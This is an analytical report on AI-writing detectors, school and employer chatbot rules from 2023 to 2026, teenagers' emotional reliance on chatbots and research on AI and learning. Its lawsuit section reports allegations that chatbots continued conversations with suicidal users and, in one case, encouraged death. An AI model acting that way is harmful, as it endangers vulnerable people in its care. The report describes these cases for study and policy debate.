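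Detectors are much less accurate on text that is partly AI-written. GPTZero and Pangram can label a document "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" essays as AI use, Pangram's false positive rate among applicants in 2022 rose from 0.5% to 11.9%. This matters for schools because surveys suggest that many more students ask chatbots for explanations or edits than hand in a chatbot's essay unchanged.

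In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. The detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited abstracts, and another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% to 49%, depending on the years the abstracts came from. After a commercial rewriting tool processed the AI versions, both detectors flagged fewer than 4%. Karr and colleagues conclude that a student who honestly uses AI for editing runs a greater risk than one who disguises a chatbot's work.

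That conclusion is a little too strong. The model had rewritten the prose, not just corrected the grammar, so the detectors correctly flagged text in which AI had chosen many of the words. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the school's rules. The experiment also didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense.

Karr and colleagues also warn that detectors flag more work outside science, since Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and only 2% of chemistry ones. But neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, including 74 in theology, so theologians may be using AI more than chemists do.

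### The contest since 2023

OpenAI launched a detector for AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and warned that it would sometimes be wrong (Fortune, 2023). Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI detector that spring. By July it had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education. Turnitin had claimed a false positive rate below 1 in 100. If people had written four-fifths of those essays themselves, even a rate of 1 in 200 would have produced 260,000 false flags. Scarfe and colleagues recount that Turnitin later found its detector performed differently in real use than in the laboratory, with more false positives when it detected only a little AI writing.

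Rewriting tools could already defeat these detectors. *AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 study of answers to test questions from 32 university courses, in which GPTZero missed 32% of ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI's detector missed 49%. After an automatic paraphrasing tool reworded the answers, the detectors missed 95% and 98%, respectively. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing cut detection of watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%, while human raters still rated 89% of the paraphrases as good in grammar or quality.

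Detectors have improved since, but so have the tools that rewrite AI text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most AI text after one such tool had altered it. Karr and colleagues' result, with a different tool and a newer version of Pangram, shows that this resistance didn't extend to every tool. A school therefore can't assume that a detector that works against one rewriting tool will work against another.

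OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. The next month, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector, pointing out that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted in 2022 were wrongly flagged. Australian Catholic University dropped the tool in March 2025, and Curtin University, also in Australia, did so in January 2026. Yet *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly.

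Universities have reasons to drop even an accurate detector. An accused student can't check how it calculated its score or easily prove that she wrote her own essay, and students who disguise AI-written work will mostly go undetected.

On the other side, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training and responsible use rather than bans, and for decisions by the whole institution instead of individual teachers. Another argument for detectors is that teachers without them will rely on their own suspicions. The ratings in Isley and colleagues' experiment imply that the admissions officers suspected about 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones. In the class of 1,000, they would correctly suspect about 145 students and wrongly suspect about 275, a worse ratio than that of OpenAI's abandoned detector. Staff who only raise concerns when they feel sure would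 accuse fewer innocent students but, like the Reading markers, would miss most AI work.

AI agents have since extended the problem beyond writing. By late 2025 several companies offered web browsers with built-in agents that can open a course website, read the material and take a quiz. A text detector is useless here. If a well-prepared student and an agent would both choose answer B, $TV$ for that answer is zero, and nobody can tell from it which of them took the quiz. Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy of collecting more samples doesn't help either if both would get everything right on a longer quiz. A university would have to watch how someone takes the quiz, or hold it in a supervised room.

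### Publishers, courts and employers

Arguments about undisclosed AI writing began in science and the courts almost as soon as they did in schools:

| Setting | An early response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks | January 2023 |
| Scientific papers | The journal *Nature* and the machine-learning conference ICML set rules on AI-generated text | January 2023 |
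| Courts | A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented | June 2023 |
| Peer review | The US National Institutes of Health barred grant reviewers from using AI to write their reviews | June 2023 |
| Job applications | Anthropic was asking applicants to write their answers without AI | By February 2025 |

The share of AI text in peer review, in which researchers assess one another's work, also kept pace with the share in student applications. An estimate from word counts suggested that AI had substantially altered about 11% of the text in autumn 2023 reviews for ICLR, another machine-learning conference. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero classed 9% of that year's application essays as AI-written. Two years later, Pangram's makers found that AI had written 21% of ICLR's reviews, and Pangram classed 23% of the application essays as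 AI-written. These figures show no sign that students were ahead, although machine-learning researchers are not typical professionals and the 2023 figures measure slightly different things.

Scientists have the same arguments about fairness. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, had chatbots polish human-written abstracts. GPTZero gave the abstracts polished by Gemini an average AI probability of 55.5%, compared with 19.8% for those polished by ChatGPT. Researchers who asked for the same help could therefore face very different levels of suspicion depending on which chatbot they used.

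Courts faced this problem early but didn't need AI detectors. The New York lawyers got into trouble because their brief cited cases that didn't exist, which anyone with a legal database could check. A judge can hold a lawyer responsible for a false citation regardless of who or what wrote it. A teacher usually can't take that approach, because an essay assignment fails if the student learns nothing from it, even if the essay is correct.

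Hiring fits the preview view better, at least in how employers responded. Applicants were not late to use AI, since job applications outranked homework among American searches mentioning ChatGPT in summer 2023. But Anthropic's request came two years after New York's ban, though one company's request doesn't show when employers in general began to object. Employers may also care less about who wrote a cover letter than schools do about who wrote an assignment, because employers can interview the applicant. They could screen résumés if they wanted to, since Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on the 192 human résumés or their AI versions in Jabarian and Imas's test.

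Among settings with good data, graduate admissions most resemble hiring. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied forbade AI, yet GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 22% of applicants in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. The speed on the logistic curve was about 1.1 from 2023 to 2024, close to the rate for American pupils' schoolwork, and 0.4 from 2024 to 2025. Each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for grades, test scores and hundreds of other characteristics. The programme didn't use detection software, so the lower chance was probably due to readers who disliked what they suspected was AI writing. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* cautions that a simple split between human and AI writing is too crude, since applicants can use AI without copying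 its output directly.

Education was well ahead of other fields in one respect, its large-scale use of AI detectors. Turnitin had checked tens of millions of essays by mid-2023, and universities were already discovering the problems that false positives and rewriting tools cause. A conference considering software to screen its peer reviews can learn from more than three years of experience at universities. That experience is much less relevant to courts, which can look up the citations.

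## School and university rules on AI, compared with employers' rules

Los Angeles's public schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within about a month of its release, and several large employers restricted it between February and May 2023. Schools acted only weeks or months before employers, and for different reasons. Since then, New York's schools and some large companies have twice changed their rules at almost the same time, with one side loosening them while the other tightened them.

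### New York bans ChatGPT and changes its mind

On 3 January 2023, New York City, the largest school district in the United States, confirmed that it had blocked students and teachers from using ChatGPT on the education department's devices and networks. The department cited harm to learning and doubts about whether the content was safe and accurate, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Government Technology reported that the block had begun in December, after schools asked for it. The block didn't cover phones or home computers, and schools that wanted to study the chatbot could request access.

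The Los Angeles school district said blocking ChatGPT would protect academic honesty while it weighed the risks and benefits. Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT* reported that, among other large districts, Baltimore County blocked the site without changing any policy, while Chicago and Philadelphia left it open.

New York City's schools began to reconsider their ban within weeks. City & State New York's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023) reported in February that officials were looking for ways to use the chatbot without encouraging cheating. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced a change of course. He wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked AI's potential to help students and teachers. His main reason was that students would need to understand AI in their working lives, and he worried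 that unequal access would widen economic gaps. He also played down the original ban, pointing out that YouTube and Netflix were on the same list of restricted sites.

That October the district announced an AI Policy Lab, which *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) called "quite a turnabout". New York City Public Schools (2026) did not release written guidance until 24 March 2026, 34 months after Banks's essay, and called it a "first iteration". By then, Pew had found that more than half of American teens had used a chatbot for schoolwork.

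### Universities and national programmes

Sciences Po, a university in Paris, announced a ban on ChatGPT on 27 January 2023 that was in effect a strict citation rule. According to a copy of the announcement collected by Université Paris 1 (2023), students could not use ChatGPT for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", unless a course leader was supervising. Those who broke the rule risked exclusion from the university. Lincoln Daily News' *Top French university bans use of ChatGPT to prevent plagiarism* adds that they could also be excluded from French higher education altogether, and that Sciences Po didn't specify how it would track use.

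The University of Hong Kong went further in February, barring students from using AI without their instructors' permission and treating suspected violations as possible plagiarism. HKFP (2023) reports that the Chinese University of Hong Kong had a similar ban, while the city's University of Science and Technology left the decision to individual teachers.

The University of Hong Kong dropped its ban on student use of AI on 3 August 2023. RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023) quotes Ian Holliday, the vice-president for teaching and learning, as saying of AI that "we know it's the future". He explained that in February the university didn't yet have the policies to make AI use fair for all students. The ban gave it almost six months to write them, and staff tried the tools in the meantime. According to HKU (2023), its Senate approved a full policy in June, and the university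 then undertook to supply AI tools to staff and students.

By 2025 some education systems were buying chatbots in bulk. California State University presented its ChatGPT Edu agreement that February as a way to give everyone equal access and prepare graduates for work. The same month, Estonia announced AI Leap, a programme to give about 20,000 pupils aged 16 and 17 access to chatbots from September and to train their teachers. It was modelled on Tiger Leap, which had brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s.

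China combined lessons about AI with limits on its use. Schools in Beijing had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year from autumn 2025, but national guidelines said primary pupils should not use open-ended text generators on their own. New York set a similar age-based limit a year later.

### Changing the exam instead of policing the essay

Universities can't easily enforce AI rules on work that students do at home, so many have changed how they assess students. Lincoln Daily News reported in January 2023 that several American universities planned fewer take-home assessments and more handwritten essays and oral exams. CGTN (2023) reported that teachers in Hong Kong who suspected AI use could call the student in to discuss the assignment, or require an extra oral or in-class exam.

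Oral exams take a lot of staff time. If each takes 15 minutes, a course with 200 students needs 50 hours of a teacher's time, while a three-hour written exam with two supervisors needs six hours of supervision. This makes oral checks more practical for a few suspicious cases than for everyone. But a three-hour exam can't test whether a student can research a topic for a month, so universities that rely on exams lose the chance to assess that skill.

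In HEPI's 2026 survey, 65% of British undergraduates said that assessment had changed significantly. Most of them had started university after ChatGPT's release, so they know current assessment better than what came before. The figure also covers any kind of change, so it doesn't show how many students now sit more supervised exams. In 2026 even Princeton held a vote on proctoring, after students had sat exams unsupervised under an honour code since 1893.

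A university that replaces essays with handwritten exams has changed how it assesses students because of AI, but it does not depend on AI any more than before, so such changes should not be counted as AI adoption. Employers have little reason to do the same, because they usually just want a good report.

### Do rules change what students do?

A block on school equipment can only stop the use that happens there. If a share $d$ of a pupil's AI use takes place on school devices or networks, and a share $m$ of the blocked use moves elsewhere, her total use falls by

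$$d\,(1 - m)$$

Suppose a pupil with a phone does 30% of her AI use at school and moves two-thirds of that to her phone. Her total use falls by 10%. A classmate whose only computer is a school laptop has a $d$ of 100% and an $m$ of zero, so his use stops. Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent of Los Angeles's schools, made the same point in August 2023. PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT’s Place in the Classroom* quotes him as saying that children with unfiltered internet at home were already benefiting from AI, while those who relied on the district were "restricted".

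The evidence on how students respond to rules is mostly indirect. Isley and colleagues studied an American master's programme that forbade AI in application essays but didn't use detection software. Applicants' use of AI kept growing, though it might have grown faster without the ban.

Many British students told HEPI that the risk of being accused of cheating put them off AI, even though nearly all had used it for assessed work. This could be because rules influence how students use AI more than whether they use it. Far more of them ask AI for explanations than put its text directly into their work. But students might do the same without any rules because they want to write their own essays, and some who paste in AI text won't admit it.

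Schools can't make students enthusiastic about an AI tool just by offering it. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes two randomised trials in which 40% to 47% of students never used the AI platform that researchers gave them. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Teenagers who choose to ask ChatGPT about their homework may not want an AI tutor that someone else has chosen for them.

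A better test became possible in September 2026, when Los Angeles blocked AI on all its students' devices. Researchers could estimate both $d$ and $m$ by surveying students there and in neighbouring districts before and after the block, asking separately about AI use at school and at home.

### What employers were afraid of

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. A person familiar with the decision told CNN (2023) that the bank was applying its limits on third-party software, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rockland Daily's *Chase Latest Organization to Restrict Use Of ChatGPT by Staff* adds that the bank feared employees would share sensitive financial information, which could lead to trouble with regulators. Amazon had warned its staff about confidential information a month earlier.

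On 28 April, after one of its engineers uploaded sensitive information to ChatGPT, Samsung temporarily barred staff in its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and televisions, from using chatbots at work. Employees who broke the rules risked dismissal (Fortune, 2023). In May, *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) reported a similar restriction at Apple and linked it to the same fear of leaks.

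Samsung's rule went further than New York's. According to KED Global, it also barred staff from typing company information into a chatbot outside work. An employer can restrict the use of its information wherever an employee is. A school has no similar reason to control what a pupil types at home, since a question about photosynthesis isn't confidential.

Employers could also solve much of their problem by buying the business versions that AI companies began selling, which came with contractual limits on what happens to customers' data. Some employers built their own tools. JPMorgan introduced an assistant called LLM Suite in 2024, using OpenAI's models. Samsung did not open its DX division to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude until June 2026, after a pilot with 2,500 employees. Herald Business reported in *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* that the company wanted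 faster decisions and a more agile organisation. In *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), OpenAI described the wider rollout to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea as one of its largest.

| Organisation | Restricted | Relaxed | Time between | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools | January 2023 | May 2023 | 4 months | Learning, safety and accuracy |
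| University of Hong Kong | February 2023 | August 2023 | Nearly 6 months | No policies yet to make use fair |
| JPMorgan | February 2023 | 2024, with its own tool | Over a year | Compliance and financial data |
| Samsung's DX division | April 2023 | June 2026 | Over three years | Leaks of company data |

Many workers didn't wait for an approved tool. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it benefits from publicising that figure. But the Danish data also show that many workers had used chatbots without encouragement from their employers. Much of this use broke no rule because many employers had none, whereas a Samsung engineer who did the same would have been defying a ban.

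### Did employers learn from schools?

New York confirmed its ban seven weeks before the news about JPMorgan and almost four months before Samsung's memo. Even this short lead may partly reflect how the restrictions became public. A school district has to tell parents and teachers when it blocks a popular website, whereas JPMorgan could use software controls it already had, and the public found out from an anonymous source. These are also famous organisations that reporters watch closely, so their dates don't show when the typical school or company acted.

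There is little sign that employers copied schools. New York cited critical thinking and Los Angeles cited academic honesty, while JPMorgan and Samsung were worried about data. Samsung imposed its ban just as New York was preparing to lift one, so it was probably not following New York's example. Fortune's report on Apple appeared on 19 May 2023, the day after Banks's essay. Three years later the positions were reversed. Samsung relaxed its restrictions in June 2026, and New York barred most of its pupils from using AI that September.

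Schools and universities most likely responded to the same product independently of employers. Both groups tended to temporarily halt its use while they worked out what to do, but any cautious organisation might do that without copying a school.

Schools are also employers, and their rules for staff are a fairer comparison with other employers' rules than their rules for students are. New York City Public Schools' current policy lets teachers use AI for lesson planning and operational tasks if the tool passes a privacy and security review. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that teachers may not use it for grading or for decisions about promotion and graduation. Most of these rules would be familiar to a bank's compliance staff. The University of Hong Kong also let its staff try AI during the months when it barred students from using it.

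Schools treat AI much as companies do when an adult wants a task done, but differently when a child is supposed to learn from doing it. This fits the special-case view and makes rules for pupils a poor guide to what employers will decide. Rules for teachers might be a better guide, but New York City also issued them late, publishing its first written guidance for teachers in March 2026, less than three months before Samsung's rollout.

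### The bans of September 2026

That guidance used a traffic-light system. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports that student use got a yellow light, which left teachers to decide when to allow it. Critics called the guidance vague, and thousands of parents signed petitions for a moratorium. In a letter quoted by News 12 New York, City Council members complained that it had no measures on AI's risks to learning or mental health. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

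On 2 September the city replaced it with a one-year moratorium. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) says that no pupil up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14) may use generative AI in school, with exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of all pupils. High schools can take part in five pilots, which are open to at most 50,000 students, or about one in six of those in the upper grades. Students in the maths pilot may use AI for 20 minutes a week, in class and never for homework.

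Los Angeles went further the same day, barring all of its roughly 378,000 students from generative AI on district devices. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting. One of them, Kelly Gonez, had thought that older students could still use AI after completing lessons on digital responsibility. Pupils and teachers may also be mistaken about their school's AI policy, so surveys that ask them about it should be read with some caution.

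Most American districts still allow more than these two, whose affected pupils make up about 2% of the country's public-school enrolment. But support for restrictions has grown elsewhere too. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes school board candidates in Chicago, which had not blocked ChatGPT in 2023, signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium. Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026) reports that Utah banned schools from using AI to grade work, and that seven states, some led by Republicans and others by Democrats, passed laws on school devices and digital tools.

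Institutions don't always ban AI in a panic, learn about it and then accept it. They can also learn more about it and decide that they want less of it, at least for some users. New York followed the first path until 2026, when it introduced a second, different ban. In 2023 the city had blocked one website for everybody, including teachers and 17-year-olds, about a month after the product appeared. In 2026, with three years of experience, it removed a whole category of software from younger children's lessons but let teachers keep using it.

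The result may be a lasting division by age and role, with wide acceptance for adults and limits for children, or a swing in local politics that the next mayor reverses. In either case, schools' current rules would be a poor guide to employers' future ones, because employers don't answer to parents. If any employers do follow New York, they will most likely be those that train beginners. A law firm might stop its trainees from drafting contracts with AI for the same reason that a school stops ten-year-olds from writing stories with it, and that would be good evidence that school rules preview employers' rules.

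### For and against keeping AI out of the classroom

The best case for New York's ban is that young children are still acquiring the skills a chatbot would replace, and that they lose little by going a year without AI. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said at the press conference that he had yet to see a study showing benefits for elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The review that Stanford SCALE describes partly supports him, since AI worked best when it assisted human tutors and was much less convincing alone. The city can end the moratorium next autumn if it turns out to be a mistake, but a child who has avoided learning to write for several years has a lot to make up.

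Large districts can also put pressure on suppliers. New York is switching off the generative features of about 38 products and will drop any product whose features it can't switch off. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor interviewed in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), hopes such moratoriums will lead to safer products for schools, though she would prefer individual schools or communities to set the rules.

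The most serious objection to the ban is that it removes only supervised AI. A nine-year-old in New York can no longer use the AI in a reading program that her teacher chose, but she can still ask a general-purpose chatbot at home to write her book report. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that richer children would learn to use AI anyway and that poor children would "suffer". Common Sense Media found that American children are about equally likely to use AI whatever their household income, which weakens his argument if the concern is access. The argument is stronger if the concern is guidance, which some parents can give much more easily than others.

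Critics also doubt that a ban can work. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that generative AI is now part of so many products that schools can't just turn it off. Google puts AI summaries above its search results, for instance, and Los Angeles could only tell students not to interact with them. But a district can stop pupils from having a chatbot write their essays in class without removing all AI.

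The case for a ban weakens as children get older. A letter quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that early exposure for everyone prevents a skills gap, and calls for changes in every American high school. That argument has little force against keeping chatbots away from seven-year-olds, but more against the Los Angeles ban, which also covered 17-year-olds who will soon be at a university or in a job where nobody stops them from using AI.

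New York has promised to study the effects, and a coalition of parents, teachers, students and experts will report in April 2027. The city imposed the moratorium on every younger grade at once, so the coalition will have no similar New York classrooms with AI for comparison. The same policy also introduced screen-time limits, whose effects will be hard to separate from the moratorium's. High schools apply to join the pilots, so the keenest ones will probably take part. If too many apply, the city could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools it selects with those it turns away.

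## Whether harms appeared first among young users

Critics of New York's first AI guidance worried about children's learning and mental health. If such harms usually reached the young first, schools could warn everyone else. Schools have given an early warning once, in a limited way, when good evidence that chatbots can hold back learning came from a school about 18 months before a comparable experiment with workers. Adults and teenagers began relying on chatbots for emotional support at about the same time. Sexual images faked with AI hurt adult women roughly six years before they became a widespread problem in schools.

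A harm can happen years before anyone publishes good evidence of it. Whether loss of skill appeared first among adults or students depends on whether one uses the date of the harm or the date of the evidence.

### Emotional reliance among teenagers

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner, on apps such as Character.AI and Replika. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of 1,060 American teenagers surveyed in April and May 2025 had used one at least once, and that over half used one at least a few times a month. The 72% figure is the most quoted on this subject.

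The 72% probably overstates that kind of use. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey's definition of companions also covered general tools such as ChatGPT. Robb, one of the survey's researchers, told Education Week that some teens may have confused companions with the models that power them, though he thought the true number was still large. About a third of teens had used companions for social interaction or relationships, including conversation practice, emotional support and romance.

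The figures for emotional support are lower. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 12% of American teens use chatbots for emotional support or advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) asked 12-to-21-year-olds whether they had sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share who had rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. That is a speed of about 0.5 on the logistic measure, half that of American pupils' adoption of AI for schoolwork.

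The Jed Foundation (2026) reports a much higher figure. It collected data from more than 5,500 pupils between October 2025 and April 2026, and nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. But that could include a pupil who was stressed about a chemistry test and asked ChatGPT to explain the chemistry. The pupils also attended schools that had already joined the foundation's mental health programmes, so they may not be typical. The foundation's national study, *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), found that only 12% of young people who reported mental health struggles used generative AI for support with them.

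| Survey | Who answered | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teens aged 13 to 17 | Used an AI companion, ever | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | The same teens | Used one for social interaction or relationships | About 33% |
| The Jed Foundation, 2025 to 2026 | Pupils in its programmes | Used AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users aged 9 to 17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
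| RAND, 2026 | Ages 12 to 21 | Sought advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Pew, from Hopelab | US teens | Used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |

Children can use a chatbot for support without depending on it. In March 2026 Common Sense Media asked children who used AI how hard they would find a month without it. One in five said very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. In *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, Zimmermann treats these answers as signs of dependency, but going a month without any useful tool can be hard. Another question comes closer to measuring dependence. Among children who used AI for homework every day, 28% had difficulty starting or finishing it when they couldn't use AI.

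### Adults relied on chatbots too

Adults formed attachments to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research on people who became emotionally dependent on Replika, which launched in 2017. Some felt that it had needs and emotions they had to look after.

Recent surveys of adults are weak evidence. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of the 507 adults in a December 2025 George Mason University survey used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% did so daily. That would put adults far ahead of teenagers, but the sample probably had too many AI users. In it, 80% of respondents aged 25 to 34 had used chatbots, while Pew found two months later that 66% of adults under 30 and 61% of those aged 30 to 49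 used them. Differences in wording may explain some of that gap.

The best adult evidence is an experiment by OpenAI and MIT, published in March and April 2025, just before the survey on teenagers' AI companions. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice modes, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that they registered their questions in advance, paid each participant $100 and used established questionnaires on loneliness and emotional dependence. After four weeks, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less.

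### Why lonely people use chatbots more

The children's data show the same pattern. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. In the Jed Foundation data, pupils who used AI for emotional support or companionship had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

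These figures could arise even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 40 of every 100 children are lonely, and 30% of lonely children use AI daily compared with 20% of the others. Then 12 of the 24 daily users are lonely, or 50%, compared with 28 of the other 76 children, or 37%. The gap of 13 percentage points would exist entirely because lonely children seek out AI more.

A third factor could also cause both. A child who has just moved to a new town may feel lonely and also have more free time to spend with a chatbot. A history of suicidal thoughts may include thoughts from before the child used AI. Common Sense Media acknowledges in its report that unhappy teens may be seeking support from AI, or that AI may be displacing healthier ways of coping.

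The randomised experiment with adults doesn't settle whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. As in the surveys, lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. A better test would randomly assign some people a daily limit.

Some randomised studies of tools built for well-being have found benefits. A Stanford review of November 2026 by Walker, Fesler and colleagues describes a six-week trial in which an AI app improved American college students' resilience and sense of connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In a two-week trial with 134 university students, AI companions raised their confidence in social situations. Neither trial studied children or the use of a general chatbot alone at night.

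### The lawsuits

The first death that the press widely linked to a chatbot was an adult's. In March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* (2023) reproduces the story, in which his widow says he would still be alive without those conversations. He had already become very anxious about the environment, and The Brussels Times dates the first signs of trouble to about two years earlier.

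Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Fortune (2025) describes the next prominent case, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but didn't end them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death, and that Character.AI and Google were settling the cases against them, which would leave the question of cause undecided in those cases.

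Adults were also prominent in the lawsuits. By the end of 2025 there were at least ten against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, involving six adults and four minors, according to Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026). Seven of the ten people had died by suicide. Minors were overrepresented, since they are only about a fifth of the American population, but with so few cases this could easily be chance rather than a sign of higher risk. Lawyers may also prefer to bring cases about children because juries are likely to sympathise with the parents.

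Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide and, the lawyers say, had no history of mental health problems. The other two plaintiffs say that months of conversations with ChatGPT gave them psychosis. No court has tested the plaintiffs' accounts.

Psychiatric Times expects chatbot companies to argue that excessive use was a symptom of an existing illness. The surveys have the same problem of reverse causation, and it is no easier to solve for one person. Pew's figure of 12% implies that about 2.5 million American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support. Some of them would die by suicide in any year even if chatbots had no effect, so a death after long conversations can't by itself show that the chatbot caused it. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is much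 stronger evidence, and such encouragement is a serious product failure whatever else contributed to the death.

The lawsuits led companies to change what children could do before changing much for adults. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Someone who looked only at company policy would therefore think the harms mainly affected children.

### An experiment in Turkish mathematics lessons

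The evidence on learning is better because researchers can give some pupils AI and withhold it from others. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to three groups and held four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

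In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils then practised on a set of problems. One group had only books and notes. The "GPT Base" group also had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The "GPT Tutor" group had a version that knew the correct answers and pupils' common mistakes, and whose instructions were to give hints without the solution. Everyone then took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores:

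| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the two AI groups add the estimated effects to the average of the first group.)

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those who had only books, but 17% worse in the exam. The margin of error on the exam result runs from about 3% to 30%, so the experiment shows some harm but not how much. The tutor removed nearly all of that harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who had only books.

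GPT Base most likely harmed pupils' exam results because they got answers from it without working them out. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Distraction by laptops doesn't seem to explain the harm, since the GPT Tutor group also had laptops and did no worse than the first group, which had none. GPT Base solved the problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its errors explained little of the harm. The researchers tested this by matching each exam problem to a similar practice problem and checking whether pupils did worse where the chatbot had made more mistakes.

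These pupils didn't notice that they had learned less. Pupils who had GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better than others in the exam. Surveys that ask students whether AI helps them learn are therefore poor evidence of whether it does.

The experiment covered one school and one subject, and the exam came straight after practice. Dolan (2026) notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the experiment measured only short-term effects. It can't show whether a pupil who uses a chatbot for three years ends up worse at mathematics.

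### When guidance helps

Walker and colleagues reviewed 52 causal studies of AI in education, up from 20 in their March review. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects.

In one of the better studies, Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. The AI group knew more, immediately and a week later. Students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better essays while they had access to it, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote without it. That comparison is weaker than the main result because students chose how to use AI, and those who had it write for them may have been less interested in the subject.

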